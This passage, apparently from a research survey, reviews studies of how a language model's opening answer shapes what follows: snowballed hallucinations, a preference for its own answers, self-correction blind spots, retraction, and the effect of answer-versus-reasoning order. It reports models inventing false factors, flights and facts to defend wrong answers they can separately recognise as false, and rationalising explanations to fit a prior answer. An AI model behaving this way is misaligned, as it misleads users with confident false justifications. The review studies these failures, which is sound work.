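The clearest effect of instruction tuning was on how much probability the models gave to wrong tokens. When the first token was wrong even though the correct concept had substantial probability, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models. In most of the base models it stayed near 0.3. This effect, which Yeom and colleagues call sharpening, matters mainly for sampling, because a more probable wrong token leaves less probability for the right one.

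Tuning did not clearly make commitment failures more common, at least in the largest models. These failures made up 41 percent of errors in the tuned Qwen2.5-72B and 42 percent in its base version. For Llama 3.1 70B, they made up 47 percent in the tuned version and 40 percent in the base version. Three of the small Qwen base models had almost no commitment failures, but they answered at most 3 percent of the questions correctly and often began with a blank line, so a measurement at the first token can easily miss knowledge the models contain.

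It is also unclear whether the result holds for longer answers. Yeom and colleagues asked one model to answer in full sentences and measured the mass at the point where it named its answer. The paper's main text gives an average of 0.77 for wrong answers, but the appendix describes it as close to zero.

For a yes/no question, sharpening could turn a slight preference for a wrong "No" into a strong one. The user would then get "No" nearly every time, and repeating the question would not reveal that the model had been close to saying "Yes".

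### Questions that can mean two things

Sometimes the first word correctly answers a question the user didn't mean to ask. In 2025, ChatGPT answered "yes" when users asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take that to mean last December, but the answer is yes if the question is whether mammoths were alive in any December. In a longer reply, ChatGPT explained that December was part of the mammoths' natural environment, which makes sense only on the second reading.

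That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT correctly answered "no" each time when one user asked about Neanderthals, steppe bison, Steller's sea cows and several other extinct species. The user suspected that news coverage made the difference. Many articles have reported that mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, long after they died out elsewhere, and were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. A model trained on those articles may associate mammoths with the words "still alive". When the user asked about mainland mammoths instead, the answer changed to "no", as this explanation predicts.

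Perhaps the association produced the "yes", and the odd reading of "December" came afterwards to justify it. But in one reply, the model first interpreted "December" as any December in the last few thousand years, and only then answered "yes".

ChatGPT made a similar mistake when a user who needed 12 stars for an art project asked whether an American flag would have 12 stars to cut out. It answered no, although the current flag has 50. It also answered no for 14 stars, but yes for 13, the number on the original flag. It seems to have taken the question to be about a flag with exactly that many stars. Even on that reading its answers were inconsistent, because it answered no for 15 and 48, and the United States has had flags with both numbers.

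The wording of a question can also supply the opening of the answer. When the user asked whether two statements were both false, ChatGPT tended to begin with "Both statements are false", even when one of them was that the Earth revolves around the Sun. The user suggested that ChatGPT copies the phrasing of the question, and that once it has written "Both statements are", it has no natural way to say that only one is false. These were informal tests, mostly on GPT-4, and GPT-5 answered the same questions correctly.

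## Why does a model defend a wrong first answer, and when does it take it back?

When a model opens with a wrong answer, it usually goes on to justify it, sometimes with claims it would reject in another conversation. Occasionally it retracts the answer instead.

### The snowballing experiment

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment so they could check the reasons a model gave for a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4, using greedy decoding and no instructions about how to answer.

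In one set, models had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In another, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the last set, they were given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and had to say whether a series of them led from one city to another, and none did. To defend a wrong answer, a model therefore had to give false factors, name a senator who didn't qualify, or use a flight that wasn't on the list.

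The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 95.7 percent of GPT-4's. ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6 percent. Both models justified every wrong answer. The researchers then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. If the model rejected the claim, they counted it as a snowballed hallucination, because the model could evidently identify it as false.

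In one example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and the last digit is enough to show the mistake, since every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Another question was whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. It correctly wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but supported its "yes" by adding that he later went to law school at the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately whether the University of Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater, GPT-4 answered no and named Bowdoin.

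| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | False claims it recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | False claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |
| Primes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |

The paper's best-known figures are that ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. These are averages over the three sets, and ChatGPT's results ranged from 37 percent for its false factors to 97 percent for its invalid flights. The 67 percent also seems slightly too high, because the paper gives ChatGPT's result on senators as 68.6 percent, but 98 out of 153 is 64 percent.

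Some false claims were not snowballed. GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this when asked separately, so the error looks like an ordinary gap in its knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues then added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. ChatGPT's wrong answers fell from 902 to 141 out of 1,500, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. But the models still snowballed in most of the answers they got wrong, including 55 of GPT-4's 58. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then made up a third to match. An early mistake in written reasoning can therefore have the same effect as a wrong first answer.

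Raising the temperature to 0.9 hardly helped. ChatGPT still gave 878 wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave 1,237. If "yes" and "no" had been nearly equally likely on most questions, sampling would have replaced many of the wrong answers with right ones, so the wrong word must usually have had a probability well above half.

The 2024 version of the paper added an open model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognised 94 percent of its false claims as false. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, a decoding method that keeps several possible responses going and picks the most probable one overall, but it did not remove the effect. GPT-4 corrected itself in very few cases.

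### The same right answer every time

Every question within a set had the same right answer. On the set of primes, a model could therefore get a perfect score by calling every number prime, or get every question wrong by calling every number composite, without testing any of them.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 became much worse at identifying primes between March and June 2023. They tested it on 500 primes from the snowballing experiment, so "yes" was again always right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) found this problem and, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both were about equally bad at telling them apart.

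Even when the models wrote out steps, they often skipped the actual work. For 19997, GPT-4 listed the primes from 3 to 139 as possible factors, stated without showing any division that none of them divides the number, and correctly concluded that it is prime.

This makes the step-by-step results harder to interpret. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4's errors on primes fell from 374 to 37 when it reasoned first. The paper appeared in May 2023, so the researchers were probably using the March version. If that version called nearly everything prime when told to think step by step, it would have scored well without doing the reasoning. This explanation fits ChatGPT less well. Its March version tended to call numbers composite in the test by Narayanan and Kapoor, yet with step-by-step prompting it got 498 of the 500 primes right in the snowballing experiment. Perhaps the different wording of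 the two prompts reversed its guess.

The right answer is never "yes" in the flight and senator sets, so they have the same weakness. But a bias toward one word can't explain all the results, because GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" to most of the flight and senator questions and "no" to most of the primes. The bias would have to differ between kinds of question.

Zhang and colleagues blamed the wrong verdicts on the limits of a single forward pass, but those limits matter only for large enough problems, and the flight maps they used were very small. Each map had two separate groups of cities, and no route in either group was longer than two flights, so checking whether the destination was within reach took two lookups. Theory doesn't rule out doing that in one pass, so GPT-4's 442 wrong answers need another explanation, such as poor training for the task or a bias toward "yes".

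The criticism matters less for the models' defences than for their first answers. Whatever made GPT-4 say "yes" about a route, it then invented a flight that it could recognise as invalid. In one response, it gave four flights that were on the list and invented a fifth that linked the two separate groups.

The prime set is weaker evidence even that models defend their wrong answers. Every factor the models gave was false, so "no" was also the right answer to every follow-up question. A model with a strong preference for "no" would first deny that 9677 is prime and then deny that 13 divides it, which would look like snowballing. On the flight questions, GPT-4 said "yes" first and "no" afterwards, so a preference for "no" could not have produced both answers.

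### Errors in longer answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for a similar effect in newer open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. The models wrote long factual answers, and an automatic check classified each claim as supported or unsupported. These answers have no opening verdict, so the study isn't a repeat of the snowballing experiment. It measures how much more likely an unsupported claim becomes after another one:

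relative risk = P(unsupported | previous claim unsupported) / P(unsupported | previous claim supported)

In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, a claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time after a supported claim and about 50 percent of the time after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio was 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model. A ratio of 1 would mean that the previous claim makes no difference.

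Part of this could be because models make many independent mistakes on difficult topics. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both kinds of claim, and the effect remained. But one part of an answer can be harder than another, so difficulty could still explain some of the effect.

Chakrabarti found stronger evidence by intervening while a model was writing. A stronger model scored the candidate tokens. Where the two models disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusual, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent. Changing only the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors, which suggests that what a model writes just after an error affects whether it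 makes another. However, some of the improvement may come from the information the stronger model provided.

The title makes larger models sound less reliable than they were. On one set of questions, the unsupported share of Qwen3-32B's claims rose from about 11 percent at the start of an answer to about 28 percent at the end. The smallest model's share rose from 63 to about 72 percent. Qwen3-32B's share grew by a larger factor but was still far lower at the end.

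### Consistency with the text so far

The simplest explanation for why a model defends a wrong answer is that it learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before. After "No, 9677 is not prime. It can be factored into", the natural continuation is a pair of numbers, but 9677 is prime, so every pair is wrong. The model can avoid another false statement only by abandoning the sentence and correcting itself, and people rarely leave such corrections in finished writing.

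Training makes this worse through what researchers call exposure bias. During most of its training, a model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, which it has had little practice doing. Zhang and colleagues considered this a likely cause of snowballing.

This explains why the invented details are so specific. In each case, the model made up the one missing fact that would make its answer true: a connection between Hale and the University of Pennsylvania, and a link between two groups of cities on the flight route.

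If a model defended its first answer only to stay consistent with the earlier text, it wouldn't matter who had written that text. Several experiments have tested this by showing a model the same answer attributed to different sources.

### A preference for its own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) gave models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, two chances to answer the same question, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Before the second attempt, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It often also saw advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer.

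Hiding the first answer in this way erases it completely, because the model's only memory of it is the text. Overall, the model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When advised to choose the other option, it switched in 85.0 percent of cases with the answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible. It never switched when the answer was visible and there was no advice.

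Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information about the town. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without reconsidering the question. They used a task that the model always got right, choosing the even number from a pair. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong number, it switched in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent when its own correct answer was visible. So the model did reconsider the question, and it usually dropped a wrong answer when the mistake was easy to see.

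In another experiment, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model, and the effect disappeared. The model switched in 33.2 percent of cases with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed each possible answer to multiple-choice questions, right or wrong, in either the model's turn or the user's turn. They then asked each of six open models how confident it was that the answer was correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they measured it.

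The evidence is mixed. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that earlier reasoning protected an answer whether it was attributed to the model or to another participant. When Qwen3.5-27B saw a note naming a wrong answer, its own correct reasoning reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points, and the same text attributed to another participant reduced it by 22.2. The study could not rule out a difference of about five points.

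Seeing its earlier reasoning made the model just as unlikely to change its answer when that reasoning was wrong. A short note with the right answer corrected 80 percent of the model's wrong answers when the earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23 percent when the model saw that reasoning as its own. Some of this gap would have appeared without the note, because the model also changed its answer unprompted less often when it saw the reasoning, and allowing for that leaves a gap of 40 points. When the note included an explanation, it corrected 71 percent of the wrong answers even with the earlier reasoning in view.

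The results may differ because Gemma was given only the letter of its earlier answer, while Qwen was given several sentences of argument. A letter alone gives a model little information except who chose it, whereas an argument can influence its answer regardless of who it is attributed to. This explanation remains uncertain because only one condition, a bare answer from another participant, would have tested it, and too many responses in that condition were cut short. Differences between the two models could also explain the results.

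In all of these experiments, a new message prompts the model to reconsider its answer. The model gets no such prompt in the middle of a response.

### Errors that a model corrects only in others

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) more closely reproduces the case of a response that opens with a mistake. It places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, then lets the model continue. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is the answer 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own response, it stopped without correcting it.

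The errors came from three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from earlier model solutions. Tsui compared how often a model reached the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. If a model with that blind spot recovered from 80 percent of the errors in a user's message, it would recover from only about 28 percent of the same errors in its own response. Two closed models also had blind spots, of 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

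The models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of these errors. But most of the errors were not their own, and some, such as 1 + 1 = 3, were ones they would almost never make. A separate test used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. They may have had the knowledge to correct more, since a model can miss an error in one setting that it knows how to fix, but these rates are still far lower than the 64.5 percent might suggest.

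Besides changing who appears to have made the error, the design changes whether the text calls for a continuation. An error in a user's message calls for a reply, but an error in the model's own response may come at a point where the response could end. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5 percent of the errors in its own response. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3 percent, close to the 89.4 percent it reached with reasoning switched on.

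The word "Wait" contains no information about the error, but it makes a correction a natural way to continue. Tsui counted such words in the data that developers use to train assistants. In five common collections, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts fit the finding that reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Additional training on text with corrections also reduced the blind spot in an ordinary model.

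Whether a model corrects an error also seems to depend on who appears to have written it. Tsui found a direction in the internal activity of two small models that corresponds to whether an error is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activity towards the "user" side made the models correct more errors in their own responses, even though the text stayed the same. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so the two methods seem to work differently.

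These findings add to the consistency explanation. The text before an error makes a defence likely, and the model's training includes few examples of a correction at that point. The model may be even less likely to correct an error it wrote itself, although the evidence for that is more mixed.

### When models retract

Yang and Jia studied retraction using answers that the models had produced themselves. One set of questions asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, and the other asked for a child of a celebrity's lesser-known parent. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked about the facts separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as the New York politician but give her correct birthplace when asked where she was born. They then placed the wrong answer at the start of the model's response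 and let the model continue.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, two conditions | Wrong answers retracted, celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Olmo2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |

When the models did retract an answer, they were usually right to. Between 77 and 99 percent of the answers they retracted were wrong, although about half of the examples in each test were correct.

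To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on three unrelated sets of trivia questions. On the new questions, the probes were poor at identifying wrong answers but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. They concluded that the probes read what the model "believes" while it is writing. By that measure, a model can treat Hillary Clinton as a correct answer even though it would give a different birthplace for her a moment later.

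"Belief" may overstate what the classifier detects, but the pattern does affect what the model writes. When the researchers shifted the activity towards "wrong" at the last token of an answer, the models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers, including many correct ones. Shifting it towards "right" nearly eliminated retractions. In this experiment, models that didn't retract a wrong answer seemed not to have detected the mistake, rather than to have detected it and not reported it.

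One reason a model doesn't take back a wrong answer is that it may stop before writing anything that would reveal the error. Llama ended its sentence or response immediately after 74 percent of its answers to the two-condition questions. When the researchers added "is" after the answer, as in "Hillary Clinton is", Llama had to say more about the person, and the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26 to 57 percent. This is probably because it often went on to mention a birthplace or profession, which put the conflict with the question in the text.

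On the celebrity questions, the extra word made no difference. Perhaps the next few words about a celebrity seldom mention the parents, so they don't reveal the mistake.

The same idea may explain why Claude took back its "no" about 2027 after writing out the date. But the right information doesn't always lead to a correction, since ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still miscounted its e's.

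### The seahorse emoji

When ChatGPT and Claude tried to produce the nonexistent seahorse emoji in 2025, they could retract one wrong symbol after another without retracting the claim that the emoji exists.

Theia Vogel, a programmer who studies language models, explained the loop in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). She suggested two reasons for the initial "yes". Many people wrongly remember seeing a seahorse emoji, and a model trained on their writing may pick up the mistake. "Yes" is also a reasonable guess, because many other sea animals have emojis.

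To see what happened next, Vogel used the logit lens on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. This technique shows which token the model would produce if the network ended after each layer. In the middle layers, she found tokens for "sea" and "horse" along with the beginning of an emoji. The model was apparently building a combined representation of a seahorse and an emoji, as it would for an emoji that exists.

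The last step of a forward pass compares the internal state with every token in the vocabulary and gives the closest matches the highest probability. When the model intends a fish emoji, the closest match is the fish emoji. No seahorse emoji exists, so when the model intends one, it produces something close, such as a fish or a horse. This step cannot indicate that the intended symbol is missing, because some token always has to get the highest probability.

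The model can detect the error only after decoding has picked the emoji and added it to the text. In the next forward pass, the input contains a horse instead of the combination the model was building towards. The text now presents a horse as the seahorse emoji, and the model can recognise that conflict with a single comparison. False factors are harder to spot because the model has to multiply or divide to check them. That may be why the emoji led to so many retractions while "13 × 745" did not.

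Recognising that an emoji is wrong doesn't help the model find the right one, because its vocabulary has no seahorse emoji. On the next attempt it builds a similar representation and compares it with the same vocabulary. The failed attempts are now part of the text and may steer it towards another wrong emoji, such as a shell or a dragon.

If a model retracts only the latest emoji, its original "yes" stays in the text and the next attempt starts from the same mistake. To get out of the loop, the model has to reconsider its claim that the emoji exists. Each failure is evidence that it doesn't, and Vogel found that some models eventually concluded this while others kept going much longer. She could examine only an open model, Llama, in this way, so she inferred her account of ChatGPT and Claude from it. Their similar behaviour makes that account plausible.

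## How much does the order of answer and explanation change the result?

Researchers measure the effect of order by asking a model the same questions under two prompts. One tells the model to answer and then explain, and the other tells it to explain before answering. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right under each prompt. Agreement is the share on which both prompts produce the same answer.

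Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right when it answers first and 85 right when it reasons first. The two sets of answers must differ on at least 15 questions, but they could differ on as many as 45 if reasoning first corrected all 30 wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones. Accuracy would rise by the same 15 points in both cases.

Answers can agree closely across the two orders and still be wrong. A model that labels every number composite would have perfect agreement between the two orders, even if every number on the list were prime.

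Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 500 pictures of everyday scenes from the Arab world, each with three plausible statements, and asked which one was true. Switching the model from reasoning first to answering first changed 39 answers. Of these, 29 went from wrong to right, eight went from right to wrong, and two went from one wrong statement to another. Errors fell from 46 to 25. A 3-billion-parameter model answering first also made fewer errors than the larger model did reasoning first. Hoque and Hossain suspect that writing about a false statement before choosing makes a model more likely to choose it.

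### From GPT-3 to 9.11

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders in four early models. They put worked examples in the prompt, with the explanation either before or after the answer, and tested the models on three sets of 250 questions. Only text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, did better on all three sets when it explained first. On puzzles about invented people, it scored 86.9 percent explaining first, 81.1 percent answering first and 72.0 percent with no explanations. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the older InstructGPT scored 41.8 percent explaining first and 59.4 percent answering first.

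The order also changed what was wrong with the explanations. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles first, 95.2 percent of its explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6 percent were true to the text of the puzzle. When it explained first, 72.8 percent were true to the text, but only 64.8 percent supported the answer that followed. Models tend to misstate the facts to support an answer they have already given, but when they explain first, they can write a sound explanation and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

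Interest in the question grew in 2024, when many people noticed that leading chatbots called 9.11 greater than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) found that Claude got this comparison right when asked plainly but wrong when told to answer before explaining. Xie then gave four models the same multiple-choice questions in both orders. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects; TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; LogiQA, a set of logic problems; and a BIG-bench task about choosing the funniest misspelling of a film or artist's name.

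Xie also tested a remedy called reflexive prompting. The model answers once in each order, then receives a third prompt containing the question, both responses, and instructions to review their logic and give a final answer. Results for two of the models follow.

| Model and test | Answer first | Reasoning first | Agreement | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 76.4% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
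| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 69.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LogiQA | 68.0% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, misspellings | 82.3% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU | 83.8% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 83.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LogiQA | 72.5% | 72.4% | 87.0% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misspellings | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |

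Neither order is better overall, but a model can score about the same in both and still change many of its answers. Claude was equally accurate in both orders on the misspellings, yet it gave different answers to almost a tenth of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.4 and 62.2 percent on LogiQA in the two orders, but its answers differed on 34 percent of the questions.

Some of these differences may not be caused by order, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Xie's benchmark compares one run in each order and doesn't measure how often a model's answers would differ between runs in the same order.

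Xie proposes agreement between the two orders as an easy test of reliability, because the models with higher agreement were usually also more accurate. But each correlation is based on only four models, and part of it follows from arithmetic. If a model is 90 percent accurate in both orders, it must give the same answer in both on at least 80 percent of the questions.

Claude's answers to two questions show how each order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude said no when it answered first. It then mentioned Wole Soyinka, the Nigerian writer who won the literature prize in 1986, and defended its answer by arguing that the prize went to him as an individual, not to the country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before choosing and answered yes. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly chose the option that vampires aren't real when it answered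 first. When it reasoned first, it noted that vampires don't exist, but then worked through the legends about them and chose "at night".

Reflexive prompting corrected both mistakes. On questions where the two orders disagreed, it was more accurate than the better single order in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and test, tied in three and was worse in two. Its largest gain was for Llama on TruthfulQA, where the model got 52 percent of the disputed questions right, compared with 38 percent when it answered first. Reflexive prompting does little when both orders give the same wrong answer, since the model almost always keeps that answer.

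Reflexive prompting takes three queries per question. A majority vote among the answers to the plain, answer-first and reasoning-first prompts also takes three and did nearly as well. It did worse than reflexive prompting in ten combinations, equally well in two and better in four. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having several attempts, and less from the model's review of them.

### When there is no right answer

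In Xie's tests, a changed answer is either an improvement or a mistake, but opinions can't be scored this way. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer a housing survey as American residents who belonged to a given political party and either rented or owned their home. The survey asked whether they would support affordable housing two miles away and an eighth of a mile away, and how they would vote on it. The models answered in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short explanation, and a short explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choices in each format with an explanation matched those made without one.

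| Model | Choice before explanation | Explanation before choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Each run was independent and used a temperature of 0.7, so some choices would have differed by chance. The middle column gives a rough idea of how many, because in that format the model chooses before it explains. Order clearly made a large difference for Gemma, whose disagreement rose from 1.4 to 35.3 percent. Phi-4's disagreement rose only from 20.6 to 29.7 percent, so much of it probably doesn't come from explaining first.

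The 64.7 percent figure shows that Gemma often expressed a different opinion after writing an explanation, but not which opinion was better. On a four-point scale, explaining first lowered Gemma's average support by 0.356 points and Qwen's by 0.161. About 30 percent of Phi-4's choices also changed, but its average hardly moved because 15.3 percent became less supportive and 14.4 percent became more so.

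All three models also mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have given it more influence on the choice, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

### Asking for an explanation

A prompt that asks for reasons can affect an answer in two ways. The model may write useful steps before it answers, or the request itself may change the answer even if no steps come first.

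Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. Adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." raised accuracy from 55.2 to 62.2 percent. When the problem contained an irrelevant passage meant to mislead the model, the same sentence raised accuracy from 43.6 to 49.1 percent.

With the added sentence, answers became more accurate and not just different, but this doesn't test the effect of order because the sentence doesn't tell the model where to put the answer. Models also explained themselves in 58.3 percent of responses without being asked, so the comparison is between more explanation and less.

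*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) compared asking models for the final answer alone with asking them to give the final answer immediately and then justify it. In both cases the model answers before writing any reasoning, so any difference in accuracy must come from the wording of the prompt. Asking for a justification improved accuracy in about 85 percent of 117 combinations of model and test. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 19.8 to 28.7 percent on AMC 8, a maths contest for younger students.

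A similar effect may explain one of Ye and Durrett's results. Text-davinci-002 gained nine points on the puzzles when it answered first and explained afterwards. Its own explanations came too late to help, so the gain must have come from the explanations in the worked examples.

Sin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 15.57 percent, but some scores were so close to zero that small gains became large percentages. On one difficult contest, Llama 3.1 8B doubled its score, but only from 1.4 to 2.9 percent. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.5 points. Writing out the steps can raise scores far more on the same problems.

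### Where reasoning first helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, between answering with a chain of thought and answering directly. The chain of thought improved results by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8 percent with a chain of thought and 56.1 percent without one.

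Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains from a chain of thought reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95 percent of the improvement came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign. This fits the limits of a single forward pass, because a calculation usually takes a series of dependent steps, while a question about common sense may not. They got better results than with a chain of thought when they had a model set up the problem and a separate program do the calculation.

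*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tested order more directly by having models answer questions of graded difficulty either before or after their reasoning. Models that write from left to right were much less accurate when they had to answer first.

Reasoning first can also make answers less accurate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. People often learn to do this without being able to say what the rules are. GPT-4o got 87.5 percent right when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it reasoned first. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also did worse with reasoning, though some by only about two points. The exception,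 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.8 points higher.

The largest drop in the paper is 36.3 points, from 94.0 percent for GPT-4o to 57.7 percent for the reasoning model o1-preview. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the models may differ in more than their reasoning.

Reasoning first also made all six vision models worse at recognising a face among others that fit the same description. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, reasoning made them need up to 331 percent more rounds of practice, perhaps because explaining leads a model to favour the rule over the exceptions. But reasoning did no such harm in three other tasks that people do worse after deliberating. In one of these, models had to weigh many features of several options, and reasoning improved their choices. People may lose track of the features, but a model has the whole list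 in its prompt.

More recent studies also find that the effect depends on the model and the task:

- In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a test of fact-checking, giving the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7 to 72.5 percent but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5 to 88.0 percent.
- *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation. It hurt on some trick questions and on simple physics, where the model's immediate answer was sometimes right.
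- On tasks that involve handling individual letters, such as recognising palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning could hurt Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B.

More reasoning isn't always better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra reasoning seems to have been partly responsible. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking for step-by-step thinking modestly improved the average performance of non-reasoning models but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little from the same request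 and took 20 to 80 percent longer.

### Models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and must decide whether the grader gives its score before or after its reasons. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1, for no problems, to 10, for severe ones. With one prompt format, an early version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when it scored first and 5.34 when it gave its reasons first, although the reasons were similar. A later GPT-4 was the exception, averaging 7.69 when it scored first and 7.54 when it gave its reasons first.

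The prompt also contained special rules, such as one to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules in a smaller test, the order made less difference to the scores. Listing the problems first may make it easier to apply a rule about how many there are. But the study didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the harsher scores were better.

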